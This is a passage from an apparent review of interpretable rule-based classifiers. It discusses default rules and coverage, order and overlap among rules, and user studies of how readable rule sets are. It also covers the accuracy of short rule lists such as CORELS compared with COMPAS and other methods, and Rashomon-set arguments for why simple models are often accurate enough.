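| Greedy variant | 91% | 0.84 | 7 | 4 |
| DefragTrees | 90% | 0.76 | 6 | 10 |
| IDS | 35% | 0.82 | 8 | 4 |
| RIPPER | 31% | 0.80 | 7 | 5 |

The greedy variant penalizes average overlap instead of limiting it for each pair, which makes it faster when the pool is large. DefragTrees simplifies a collection of decision trees by merging regions, and its rules can have many conditions, up to 23 on the spam data.

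GraphRules covered far more cases than IDS with about as many rules, and was slightly more accurate. But IDS's 35% coverage is hard to reconcile with the 87% that Lakkaraju and colleagues reported. The two studies used different datasets, candidate rules and tuning. Antony and colleagues sampled the IDS weights from the range 1 to 500 and mention no limit on uncovered cases. The 35% may therefore reflect the lack of such a limit rather than the most that IDS can cover.

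### How a model can be accurate when its rules cover few cases

A classifier's accuracy is an average of two parts:

```
accuracy = coverage × accuracy of the written rules
         + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of the default rule
```

When coverage is low, overall accuracy depends mostly on the default rule. In Antony and colleagues' tests on data from a bank's marketing campaign, IDS covered 10% of clients and was 89% accurate. Even if every written rule was always right, the default rule must have been right for at least 88% of the remaining clients. On census data about income, IDS covered 6% of people and was 81% accurate, so its default rule must have been right at least 80% of the time.

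A default alone can be accurate if one class is much more common than the other. Chen and Rudin (2017), in *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists*, used another version of the bank data, with 45,211 clients. Of those clients, 39,922 did not sign up for the deposit account on offer, so a classifier with no rules and a default of "no" would be right 88% of the time. An accuracy of 89% on this data is therefore weak evidence that the written rules are any good.

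The same imbalance makes high coverage easier. On the bank data, a rule that predicts "no" from a condition unrelated to the outcome would be right about 88% of the time. Antony and colleagues tried minimum accuracies between 60% and 95%, and such a rule would meet the lower ones. GraphRules covered 99% of the bank's clients and was 90% accurate, but some of its rules might have been little more informative than the default. An inspector should compare each rule's confidence with how common the class it predicts is.

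Some methods deliberately leave one class to the default. The rule sets in *Bayesian rule sets for interpretable classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2016), like Chiu's, have rules for only one class. RIPPER also normally produces no rules for the last class it considers. With two classes, such a model's explicit coverage is the share of cases it assigns to the class with rules, so low coverage may mean only that this class is rare.

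### Can a reader work out what the default means?

Antony and colleagues object to default rules because a person then gets a decision "the logic of which is unknown to the individual". The 20-person table shows where this is right and where it goes too far. CBA's list makes the same predictions as the original two-rule list:

```
if not P and not Y, then not re-arrested
else if not P and J, then not re-arrested
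else re-arrested
```

The rules in CBA's list cover 9 people, and those in the original list cover the other 11. Each list's default therefore classifies the people whom the other list's rules cover. The four-rule set combines both pairs of rules, so everyone matches at least one rule, and no one matches rules that predict different classes. It needs no default, but it has twice as many rules as either list.

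A reader who has the whole list can therefore work out when its default applies. A person reaches the default in CBA's list by failing both rules. Failing "not P and not Y" requires P or Y, and failing "not P and J" requires P or not J. P alone is enough to fail both, and a person without P must have Y and not J. So the default applies when "P, or Y and not J" is true, which is the same condition as in the original list.

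Working out which cases no rule covers quickly gets harder as rules are added. If a classifier has *k* rules with *w* conditions each, negating them gives up to *w*^*k* combinations before any simplification. Seven rules with four conditions each, roughly the upper end of what GraphRules produced on average, give up to 16,384. Many would simplify or contradict each other, but few people could work that out by eye. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) raise the same problem in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* for models that have rules for only one class.

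Confirming that the default applies to one particular person is much easier, because it takes only one failed condition from each rule, or at most seven facts for seven rules. So anyone who has the full model can work out the default's logic, but a person who asks which rule produced their own decision gets no direct answer. This matters most if the default produces the harmful decision, as it does in CBA's list.

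The reader also needs to know how the software chose the default class. Filip and Kliegr point out that IDS, as Lakkaraju and colleagues ran it, uses the most common class in all the training data, while CBA uses the most common class among the cases that no rule matches. The rules in CBA's list make 2 mistakes with CBA's default of "re-arrested". If the default were instead "not re-arrested", the more common class among all 20 people, the classifier would predict that nobody is re-arrested and make 9 mistakes.

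Measures of size usually give little weight to the default. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) defines size as the total number of conditions in all the rules, plus one for the default. The default therefore adds the same amount whether it decides 90% of cases or none.

### When several rules match

In a rule list, the first rule that matches a case decides it, so each later rule applies only to the cases that earlier rules left undecided. When CORELS was limited to single conditions, it found a list of three rules for the 20 people: "P, so re-arrested", then "not Y, so not re-arrested", then "J, so not re-arrested". Ten people have a job (J), but the first two rules decide eight of them. The third rule therefore decides only the two people who meet the full condition "not P, Y and J".

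The order matters less if all the written rules predict the same class. The three rules that CORELS learned from the Florida data all predict re-arrest, so they give the same predictions in any order. Putting "more than 3 priors" first would change which rule explains the prediction for a 19-year-old man with 5 priors, but not the prediction itself.

Lakkaraju and colleagues count the conditions of all earlier rules when they measure the length of a rule in a list. On the medical data, they report an average length of 8.6 conditions for CBA's 32 rules and 3.2 for IDS. Their definition can't produce the CBA figure, because even if every rule had only one condition, the lengths would run from 1 to 32 and average 16.5. The definition also favours rule sets, because it adds nothing to a rule's length for the method that decides between overlapping rules.

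According to *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020), rule sets are generally considered easier to interpret than rule lists because their structure is flatter. Yang and van Leeuwen argue that most rule sets have a hidden order. For instance, when several rules cover a case, IDS applies the one with the highest F1 score, which combines a rule's confidence with the share of its predicted class that it covers. In the earlier example, "P, so re-arrested" and "J, so not re-arrested" contradict each other for three of the 20 people. The rule about P has an F1 score of 0.82 and the rule about J has 0.76, so IDS applies the rule about P. The second rule therefore means "J, so not re-arrested, unless P", but a reader who sees only the two rules can't know this.

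Yang and van Leeuwen propose TURS, a method in which each rule gives a probability and no rule outranks another. If a case matches several rules, TURS uses the outcomes of all the training cases that match any of them. For the three people with both P and J, it would use the 15 people who have P, J or both. Seven of those 15 were re-arrested, which gives a probability of 47%. The separate rules give 88% and 20%, so neither would explain this result well.

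TURS discourages such conflicts when it learns the rules. Mixing two groups with very different outcomes produces estimates that fit the data poorly, and Yang and van Leeuwen prove that some loss of fit is unavoidable in the population as a whole. Overlap between similar rules does little harm. "P" and "Y and not J" have re-arrest rates of 88% and 80%, and the rate for everyone who matches at least one of them is 82%, so either rule is a fair explanation for someone who matches both.

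IDS also penalizes overlap, but only among the cases in its data. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) points out that its rules can still contradict each other for new cases. If the 20-person table had lacked the three people with both P and J, the rules about P and J would not have overlapped in the data, but they would have contradicted each other for the first new employed person with more than 3 priors. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev knew of no method for learning decision sets that guarantees a prediction for every possible case without a default and also rules out contradictions. The four-rule set does both, but there are only eight possible profiles in this example.

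### Contradictions and redundant conditions in common software

Siala and colleagues measured how often rules could contradict each other in models from widely used software. For every pair of rules that predict different classes, they used a SAT solver to check whether any possible case could satisfy both. Orange, a data-mining program, produced 127 decision sets with an average of 175 rules. In the sets that the researchers could check within an hour, about half of these pairs could conflict. For Boomer, which produced 180 sets with an average of 97 rules, the figure was 99%.

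These percentages count pairs of rules, including pairs that only a very unusual case would satisfy, so half of the pairs overlapping doesn't mean that half of all predictions involve a conflict. Boomer's result is also to be expected, because it adds up the contributions of many overlapping rules to improve accuracy. But Siala and colleagues' proof that a matching rule gives a minimal reason depends on there being no contradictions, so it doesn't apply to most of these models.

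The proof also requires that no condition is redundant. A condition is *locally redundant* if the rest of its own rule already implies it, like "under 65" in a rule that also requires "under 21". It is *globally redundant* if removing it would add only cases that other rules for the same class already match. For example, a set might contain these two rules:

```
if P, then re-arrested
if not P and Y and not J, then re-arrested
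```

The condition "not P" is globally redundant. Without it, the lower rule would also match the two people who have P, Y and no job, but the upper rule already matches them.

Redundant conditions were rare in the rule sets from Orange and Boomer but common in decision trees. Siala and colleagues trained 196 classification trees with the Python package scikit-learn and finished checking 175. All 175 had globally redundant conditions, which made up a third of their conditions on average, and 123 also had locally redundant ones. They also tested 177 classification trees from Interpretable AI, a company whose software searches for optimal trees. Of these, 135 had globally redundant conditions, but the average share in those trees was only 10%.

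Trees avoid overlap because every case follows exactly one branch, which is also why they repeat conditions. In the example, "not P" ensures that no one is covered by both rules. Removing it saves a condition but leaves two people covered by both, which is harmless because both rules predict re-arrest. This trade usually helps the reader. However, removing a condition that separates rules for different classes would give contradictory predictions for any case that both rules then cover.

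### Falling rule lists

Wang and Rudin (2014), in *Falling Rule Lists*, made the order itself informative. Each rule in their lists gives a probability, and the probabilities can only fall from top to bottom. The default always has the lowest. They learned this list from data on 961 breast tumours:

| Condition | Risk that the tumour is malignant | Patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular shape, age 60 or over | 85% | 230 |
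| Spiky margin, age 45 or over | 78% | 64 |
| Ill-defined margin, age 60 or over | 69% | 39 |
| Irregular shape | 63% | 153 |
| Lobular shape, density 2 or more | 40% | 63 |
| Round shape, age 60 or over | 26% | 46 |
| None of the above | 10% | 366 |

A reader who cares only about high risks can stop reading the list early. Wang and Rudin's other example predicts which of 7,944 patients will return to hospital within 30 days. A hospital that wants to follow up every group with a risk above 20% needs only the top three of the list's eight rules, which cover 1,385 patients. No group further down the list has a higher risk. With an ordinary rule list, the hospital would have to read every rule to be sure it had found all the high-risk groups.

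The rules still depend on their order. The fourth row in the tumour list gives a 63% risk of malignancy for an irregular shape, but only for patients who match none of the rows above it. The first and fourth rows classify 383 tumours in total, of which 293 (77%) were malignant.

The default is easier to interpret in a falling rule list because the list shows its risk and number of patients. But the default can still contain many of the cases that matter. The 366 tumours in the default row include 38 malignant ones. In Chen and Rudin's list for the bank data, only 7% of the clients in the default signed up, but the default covers 74% of all clients, so it contains 45% of those who signed up.

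The two-rule list for the 20 people is a falling rule list, because its re-arrest rates fall from 88% to 67% and then to 0% for the default. Other data may not allow one. Chen and Rudin give an example with 19 cases, 14 of them positive, where the only available rule matches 8 positive and 3 negative cases. The positive rate is 73% among the cases the rule matches and 75% among the rest. Because the rate rises, a falling rule list can't include the rule, even though chance could easily explain such a small difference. Chen and Rudin therefore also developed "softly" falling lists, which penalize a rise instead of forbidding it.

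### Leaving cases undecided

A classifier can also return no answer when no rule matches, instead of using a default. *An Interpretable Rule Creation Method for Black-Box Models based on Surrogate Trees* (2024) describes one such method, SRules, which finds rules that meet a chosen level of precision and gives no explanation for cases those rules don't cover. Raising the required precision leaves fewer rules, which cover fewer cases. SRules can then run again on the uncovered cases to look for more rules.

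In the 20-person table, the rules "P, so re-arrested" and "not P and not Y, so not re-arrested" together cover 15 people and classify 14 correctly. The other five people are under 21 and have few priors. Two of them were re-arrested and three were not, so predicting "not re-arrested" for all five by default would add two mistakes. A court could instead ask a judge to review these five cases without a prediction.

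Abstaining works only if the written rules cover both classes. Without its default, the list that starts with "if P, then re-arrested" could never predict that someone will not be re-arrested. Coverage also determines how many cases people have to decide themselves. At the average coverage Antony and colleagues measured, GraphRules would leave about 3% of cases undecided and IDS about 65%. The undecided cases may also come mainly from one group. In this example, everyone without a prediction is under 21. Users therefore need to know which people get no prediction, as well as how many.

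## Do people inspect shorter rule sets faster and more accurately?

In experiments, people usually answer questions about a rule set faster when it has fewer rules. It is less clear that they answer more accurately, and there is little evidence on whether they find more faults. When people judge how believable individual rules are, they sometimes prefer rules with more conditions.

### How much time does each extra rule take?

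Researchers from Harvard University and Google measured this in two series of experiments. They wrote rule sets about the food and medicine that fictional aliens needed, so that participants would rely only on the rules. Each participant saw a few facts, such as the weather or an alien's symptoms, and rules such as "if rainy, then dairy or vegetables".

Narayanan and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, asked crowd workers whether a recommendation followed from the rules. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, kept this task and added two others. One was to work out a suitable recommendation, and the other was to decide whether changing one fact about the alien would make a good recommendation bad or a bad one good. The researchers recruited 600 people for the 2018 study and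 900 for the 2019 study, and analysed the answers of the 452 and 367 who did well enough on practice questions.

Some participants saw rule sets of 2 to 10 lines, with one rule per line. Others saw sets with different numbers of new concepts, such as "windy", which one set defined as "checking the news or coughing". A third group saw sets that differed in how often they repeated the same conditions. The table shows how many more seconds participants took to answer correctly for each added line, new concept or repeated condition.

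| Each additional | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Term in the recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| New concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

A ten-line set took 26 to 30 seconds longer than a two-line set in the first series, but only 8 or 9 seconds longer in the second. One possible reason is that Lage and colleagues made every fact appear three times in each set, regardless of length, so participants could skip most of the extra lines. Participants in both series also rated longer sets as harder to use.

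Lage and colleagues write that extra lines had a statistically significant effect on time only for food, but their p-values suggest the effect was significant only for medicine. The p-value was 0.003 for food and 0.00001 for medicine, and the cut-off was about 0.0008 after correcting for the number of tests. They probably swapped the two.

New concepts slowed participants more than extra lines did, partly because participants had to use every new concept to reach the answer. They also answered 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept's definition each time instead of naming it, although the researchers had expected names to help. A list of three rules could therefore be slow to read if its conditions use terms defined elsewhere, such as a "high-risk" category with its own formula.

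Neither series tested rule width. The terms in the table are part of the recommendation, and the researchers varied those because readers could scan the conditions quickly. The closest evidence on width comes from decision trees, where each leaf corresponds to one rule and deeper leaves correspond to wider rules.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 students, data-mining experts and other IT specialists about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. The time they needed depended mostly on how deep into the tree they had to read. When they classified a case, a deeper leaf made them significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons. The number of leaves mattered less, and mainly for nontrivial questions, but its effect was larger when participants had to look at more of the tree, for example to decide whether the tree agreed with a statement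 about the subject.

This fits the earlier distinction between tracing one decision and checking a whole classifier, but in a rule list each extra rule also makes the default prediction slower to trace.

When participants rated how hard a tree was to understand, their ratings correlated more strongly with its number of leaves (0.97 across 11 trees) than with its depth (0.57). So people may judge a large classifier as hard to read even if most questions about it can be answered by following a short path.

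### Do people predict shorter rule sets more accurately?

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) was among the first studies to test this. The participants were business students with no experience of decision tables, trees or rules. They used these models, in different sizes, to classify a case, check a statement against the model, and decide whether two models were equivalent. The students generally answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently with larger models, though the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. They did best with decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case.

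Narayanan and colleagues found that accuracy fell as rule sets grew. They describe the effect as small, but it may be larger. They report coefficients of −0.012 for food and −0.017 for medicine for each extra line, and say these come from a logistic regression. If so, going from 2 to 10 lines would lower an accuracy of 90% to about 89%. However, each experiment had only about 1,000 answers, too few for a logistic regression to give the reported p-values for such a small effect. The figures fit an ordinary linear regression much better, which would mean that accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points per line, or 9 to 14 points between 2 lines and 10.

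Lage and colleagues found no clear effect of length on accuracy. They had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this made people take longer over difficult questions instead of making more mistakes. The results also don't rule out a moderate effect. If people answered 90% of questions correctly with two lines, the results for food would be compatible with around 85% at ten lines.

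The type of question mattered much more than the length of the list. Questions about a changed fact took 14 to 21 seconds longer than questions that asked for a recommendation, about as much time as 14 to 18 extra lines would have added. The odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high. Shortening the list may not make these questions much easier, though they matter to a defendant who wants to know whether finding work would change the prediction.

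Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, also found that such questions were hard, even with very small models. They trained a neural network to classify mushrooms or wines and explained it to 340 crowd workers. Each participant saw a decision tree with two or three levels (at most four or eight leaves), a list of weights, or a mixture of the two. The size of the explanation made no significant difference. The table shows how often people who saw only trees predicted the network's output correctly.

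| | Tree on the screen | From memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushrooms | 79% | 64% |
| Wine | 75% | 64% |

The tree agreed with the network in 90% of these cases, so anyone who followed it perfectly would have scored 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants who could see the tree scored 11 to 15 points below that 90%, and those without it did much worse. A judge who learned a rule list in a training session may therefore still need a copy at hand.

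When participants had to change one feature of a wine to change the network's prediction, they succeeded 27% of the time after seeing trees and 44% after seeing weights. But the trees only approximated the network, so moving a wine just past a threshold in the tree didn't always change the network's prediction. People might do better if the tree itself were the classifier.

### How the order of the rules affects readers

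Lakkaraju and colleagues showed 47 students in a data-mining course at Stanford University either an unordered rule set learned by IDS or an ordered Bayesian rule list. Both came from the medical records of patients with one of six diseases. The students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether given facts were enough to be sure of a diagnosis. They also wrote a description of all the characteristics of patients with a particular disease.

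| | Rule set | Rule list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True-or-false answers that were correct | 97% | 82% |
| Seconds per question | 28 | 36 |
| Written descriptions that were correct | 81% | 17% |
| Seconds per correct description | 113 | 397 |

The rule set had 12 rules and the list had 11, so the number of rules can't explain the difference. Many students who read the list forgot that a rule applies only if no earlier rule does. Others described only one of several rules for a disease, a mistake students also made with the rule set.

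The comparison may have favoured the rule set. IDS needs a tie-breaking method when a patient matches rules for different diseases, so one matching rule isn't always enough to be sure of the prediction. The guidelines for marking the descriptions mention the "if-then" structure of the rules but not the tie-breaking method, so the evaluators probably accepted answers that ignored it.

The list's disadvantage should also be smaller when all its rules predict the same class, as in the Florida list. The medical list covered several diseases, so a reader who ignored the order of its rules could easily reach the wrong prediction.

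The students who read the rule list answered 82% of the true-or-false questions correctly (guessing would give 50%), but only 17% of their descriptions were right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports a similar gap for a different kind of explanation.

In this 2026 paper, participants tried to predict an AI system's decisions using a visual overlay on the data. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, only 12 could state the rule behind them. Nine stated a wrong rule and two saw no pattern. Predicting decisions accurately is therefore weak evidence that a reader understands the rules.

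### Do people find more faults in a readable model?

The experiments with aliens can't show whether people inspect shorter rule sets faster and more accurately. Participants checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules, but because the aliens were invented, participants had no background knowledge for judging whether a rule itself was wrong. A doctor would use such knowledge to spot a suspicious condition in a rule.

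*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested fault-finding more directly, in experiments with 3,800 people. The experiments used linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, to predict house prices. The models used either few or many features, and only some participants could see how their model worked.

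Participants were best at predicting a model's output when the model used few features and they could see how it worked. But seeing how it worked didn't make them more likely to follow the model when doing so would have helped. It also made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

This result may not carry over to rule lists. A reader of a linear model has to consider every weight, while a reader of a rule list can often stop at the first matching rule. The mistakes in the experiments were also bad predictions for particular homes, rather than conditions that don't belong in the model. Still, the experiments are a good reason not to assume that people who can read a model will catch its mistakes.

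Two of Piltaver and colleagues' tasks come closer to checking a whole classifier. In one, participants decided whether a tree agreed with a statement about a subject they knew, and experts and students did equally well. In the other, they used the tree to discover something new about unusual cases, and experts were right 89% of the time, compared with 64% for students. The accuracy gap was far smaller when participants only had to classify a case. Experts were right 99% of the time, and students made about three times as many mistakes.

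All the students had taken at least an introductory course in data mining, and no tree had more than 11 leaves. So even with a small model, people may be able to apply the rules without learning something from them. Results from students and crowd workers may also be a poor guide to how well a trained inspector would do.

### Why can a longer rule seem more plausible?

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, asked people which of two rules seemed more believable. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule about the same subject, and the two usually matched a similar number of cases. In one pair, the shorter rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, while the longer rule required a broad gill, a smooth stalk, one ring and brown spores.

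258 crowd workers gave 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs of rules. The table shows the rank correlation between the rules' difference in length and people's preferences. A positive number means that people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 0.20 |
| Deaths in traffic accidents | 80 | 0.05 |
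| Film ratings | 32 | −0.01 |

The first two correlations were statistically significant, and the other two were not. People didn't prefer shorter rules for any of the four subjects. The instructions told them they didn't need to check whether a rule was correct, so the experiment measured only how convincing the rules seemed.

Fürnkranz and colleagues relate this to an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, who had been concerned with social justice as a student, and 85% said she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. People seem to have judged the descriptions by how well they fit Linda, and the extra detail improved the fit.

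Preferring a longer rule isn't always a mistake of this kind, because an extra condition can raise a rule's confidence. But in most of the pairs Fürnkranz and colleagues used, the two rules had about the same confidence, so the extra conditions didn't make the longer rule more accurate.

Some experts have also found short rules unconvincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules because they were too short, and preferred a model that showed a weight for every feature. In a 2011 study by Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson, students found larger models easier to understand for labour contracts but preferred smaller ones for contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson thought this was because the students knew more about labour contracts. If they are right, professionals may want more detail than the crowd workers in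 most experiments.

One compromise is to keep the rule short and list related facts beside it. Medical experts in a 2003 study by Dragan Gamberger and Nada Lavrač found rules more plausible with such *supporting factors*. For example, "P, so re-arrested" could come with a note that 7 of the 9 people who were re-arrested had no job, compared with 3 of the 11 who were not re-arrested. But a defendant could easily think that having no job contributed to the prediction, although the rule doesn't use it.

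A rule set with fewer rules can also be less plausible. Fürnkranz and colleagues learned two rule lists from the same data to identify poisonous mushrooms. Both match all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones.

| | First list | Second list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 11 | 7 |
| Conditions in total | 13 | 35 |
| Conditions in the widest rule | 2 | 7 |

Most rules in the first list have a single condition, such as a foul smell. The second list has fewer rules, but a reader has to check nearly three times as many conditions. Fürnkranz and colleagues think the second looks more convincing, although the first may be easier to apply. CORELS, which doesn't count the conditions in a rule, would also give the second list a better score if its candidates included rules with that many conditions. The first list is probably better for someone classifying mushrooms by hand.

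### Is there a maximum number of rules that people can inspect?

None of these experiments supports a fixed size limit, such as 20 rules. The rule sets about aliens had at most 10 lines, the trees had at most 11 leaves, and the medical rule set had 12 rules. Huysmans and colleagues suggested that models become much less useful beyond some level of complexity. The later experiments didn't identify such a point and mostly found that answers took longer as the model grew.

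The old estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind doesn't provide a limit either. Lage and colleagues point out that one item can be a whole group. For instance, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. The estimate is also about memory, and a person who has the rules on paper doesn't need to remember all of them.

A sensible limit on the number of rules depends on how much time the reader has and what they need to do. CBA's classifier for German credit had 172 rules. If each line added as much time as in the experiments with aliens, answering one question about it would take 3 to 11 minutes longer than for a two-rule list. This is only a rough illustration, because it extrapolates far beyond the sizes tested. An auditor with a week might accept that delay, but a judge with a full day of hearings probably couldn't.

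### Does a default rule make a classifier harder to read?

None of these experiments varied explicit coverage separately, so they don't show how it affects readers. Every case in a decision tree reaches a leaf, so the experiments with trees had no uncovered cases. When Lage and colleagues changed a fact about an alien, the alien always matched another line, so participants never had to work out what a default rule would do.

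Lakkaraju and colleagues showed students two classifiers that differed slightly in coverage. But only one, a rule list, was ordered, so we can't tell from the results whether coverage made any difference.

A fairer test would use two classifiers that make the same predictions. In the 20-person table, for example, the original two-rule list with a default makes the same predictions as the four-rule set that covers everyone. Researchers could give each version to a different group and ask them to explain particular predictions. They could also add a faulty rule to both versions and see who notices it. Readers of the four-rule set might find it easier to explain why someone was predicted not to be re-arrested, but they would have seven conditions to check instead of three.

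## How much accuracy does a smaller rule set cost?

For noisy outcomes such as re-arrest, a list of three rules can be about as accurate as much larger models. A short rule set can lose a lot of accuracy when the outcome depends on many small factors at once, because it can't express that pattern. Researchers usually measure the loss by plotting accuracy against the number of rules.

### The curve of size against accuracy

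The first rules in a list usually capture the strongest patterns. For the 20 people, one rule cuts the mistakes from 9 to 3, and a second cuts them to 2, the fewest possible with these features.

Extra features would remove that limit, but not always usefully. Suppose each person's record also contains ten coin tosses. Three people are under 21 and jobless with few priors, and police re-arrested two of them. The chance that at least one toss separates the third person from those two is 94%. If only the third person got heads on toss 4, a list could begin with "not P, Y, not J and heads on toss 4, so not re-arrested" and make one fewer training mistake.

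That rule only fits noise. If police re-arrest two thirds of new people with this profile, the original list is correct for 67% of them. The longer list gives half of them the opposite prediction, so it is correct for only 50%.

To draw the curve, an analyst sets some cases aside and learns lists of different sizes from the rest, for example by varying λ. The analyst then plots accuracy on the training cases and on the held-out cases against the number of rules. Repeating this with other splits of the data shows how much the results vary by chance.

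As rules are added, training and held-out accuracy usually both rise at first, then training accuracy keeps rising slowly while held-out accuracy levels off or falls. A common choice is the smallest list whose held-out accuracy is within one standard error of the best. If held-out accuracy is still rising at the largest size that someone could reasonably read, then keeping the list readable sacrifices some accuracy. The analyst needs fresh cases to measure the chosen list's accuracy, because the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is.

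The best size depends on how noisy the data are. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) randomly changed some outcomes in four real datasets and trained decision trees on them. As they changed more outcomes, the gap between training and held-out accuracy widened for trees of a given depth, and the best tree became shallower.

### CORELS compared with other methods

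On the Florida data, the lists of three or four rules that CORELS learned at λ = 0.005 correctly classified 66.5% of the people left out of training. COMPAS correctly classified 66.0% when Angelino and colleagues counted its medium and high scores (5 to 10) as predictions of re-arrest. The difference is three or four people in each test set of about 690. Accuracy varied much more than that between test sets, with a standard deviation of nearly 2 percentage points for both CORELS and COMPAS.

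Angelino and colleagues also tested eight other methods: logistic regression, support vector machines, AdaBoost, random forests, the tree programs CART and C4.5, RIPPER, and a faster version of Bayesian rule lists. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. CORELS did about as well as COMPAS even when it could use only age and number of priors. It then returned the same two rules for all ten training sets:

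```
if more than 3 priors, then yes
else if under 25 and 2–3 priors, then yes
else no
```

The comparison has two weaknesses. Angelino and colleagues ran most of the other programs with default settings, which may not have suited these data. They also gave those programs age and priors in the same broad groups that CORELS used, so a random forest couldn't distinguish 4 priors from 20. The results therefore show that using a short list only slightly reduced accuracy once the data were grouped, but not how much the grouping itself reduced it. COMPAS uses over 130 inputs and was no more accurate, which is partial evidence that the grouping had little effect too.

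When Angelino and colleagues varied the settings of the tree and rule programs, CORELS's short rule lists still matched the accuracy of larger models. No method overfitted much, so there was little sign of accuracy falling as models grew.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for the New York weapon data because so few people had weapons. Angelino and colleagues instead reported the *true positive rate*, the share of people with weapons that a model flags, and the *false positive rate*, the share of people without weapons that it flags. On the smaller dataset, logistic regression, support vector machines and AdaBoost had the highest true positive rates but also the highest false positive rates. CORELS, with three rules, had an intermediate true positive rate and a fairly low false positive rate. C4.5 produced large trees at every setting they tried.

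On the larger dataset, the CORELS paper compares CORELS with a point score that Goel and colleagues proposed in 2016. They started with a regression on 7,705 variables and reduced it to three reasons for suspicion. A suspicious object adds 3 points, while a suspicious bulge and the sights or sounds of criminal activity add 1 each. Officers would search anyone whose total reached a threshold.

CORELS's lists had two rules at λ = 0.01 and usually four at λ = 0.005. All of them found at least 40% of the weapons on average while flagging well under 25% of the stops, and some found more than half. With a threshold of 1, the point score found about as many weapons as the best CORELS list but flagged over 30% of the stops. With higher thresholds, it found less than 25% of the weapons. The short lists did better than the equally simple point score partly because they could use other features, such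 as whether the stop was on public transport.

### Why a simple model is often accurate enough

When nine methods perform about equally well, it is reasonable to suspect that the Rashomon set is large. In her argument, Rudin uses this term for the set of models that are about equally accurate. Formally, it contains every model whose training error is within a tolerance θ of the lowest possible. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all models under consideration that belong to the set.

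A classifier for the 20 people can predict either class for each of the eight profiles, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible classifiers. The best ones make 2 mistakes. With θ = 0.05, which allows one extra mistake, the Rashomon set contains 6 of the 256 classifiers. One of the six is the simple rule "re-arrested if P, otherwise not".

This rule is in the set because of noise. If police had re-arrested everyone in the two mixed profiles, the best classifier would make no mistakes, only 2 of the 256 classifiers would be within one mistake of it, and the rule about P would make 3 mistakes. In this example, changing two people's outcomes triples the size of the set and makes a one-rule model nearly as good as the best.

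Random noise in the outcomes narrows the accuracy gap between models. If chance reverses each outcome with probability ρ, a model with error *e* has error *e* + ρ(1 − 2*e*) on the noisy outcomes, so the gap between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. At ρ = 20%, errors of 10% and 15% become 26% and 29%, and a gap of 5 points becomes 3. This matters less if the noise comes from clerical mistakes instead of real uncertainty, because the more complex model would still be 5 points better at predicting what actually happened, even though its measured advantage would be only 3.

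Semenova, Chen and colleagues describe how noise can lead an analyst to a simpler model in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample. In the example above, the standard error on 1,000 cases rises from about 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.
2. A model that looks best on the training data is then more likely to have been lucky, so it does worse on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this on held-out data and switches to a simpler kind of model, such as a shallower tree.
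4. A larger share of these simpler models are close to the best of their kind, so an even simpler one may perform well too.

For the last step, Semenova and colleagues computed Rashomon ratios for 19 datasets and found that they fell as the models became more complex. They also proved this for full decision trees under certain conditions, one of which is that every leaf of a good tree must classify clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly. They acknowledge that experiments support the link between noise and large Rashomon sets better than theory does. The argument is also weaker against a random forest, which averages many trees so that luck in one tree matters less.

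An earlier paper gives conditions that guarantee a simple, accurate model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, require that:

- the complex models have a large Rashomon set;
- a small change to a model causes only a small change in its loss, the measure of how badly it fits;
- every good complex model has a simple model close to it.

They illustrate why the number of good models matters with an example of 100,000 complex models, 1% of which are good. If the simple models were a random sample of these, 526 would be enough to be about 99% certain that the best simple model is nearly as good as the best complex one. If only 0.1% were good, it would take 5,156. They call the example artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random, and they say most of the conditions are hard to verify in practice.

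They suggest running several standard methods before searching for a simple model. If all of them perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large and the search is more likely to succeed. The Florida results fit this pattern. But *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that, although most real tabular datasets seem to have many good models, it is easy to construct datasets with very few.

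### Many small factors

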